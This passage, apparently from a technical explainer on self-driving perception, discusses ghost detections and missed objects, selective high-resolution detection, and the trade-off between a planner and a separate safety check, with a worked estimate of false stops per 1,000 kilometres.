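Selective high-resolution detection, as in DGSP, can help with ghosts and misses that come from low image resolution, at the cost of extra computation.

Remedies for ghosts and misses can conflict. For example, a planner that learns to ignore faint boxes may also ignore real objects. A separate check can catch some of these objects, but it adds false stops. If the planner stops for a ghost once every 500 kilometres and the check does so once every 1,000, the car makes about three false stops per 1,000 kilometres. Letting the check cancel the planner's braking would remove some of these stops, but the car could then hit an obstacle that only the check misses.
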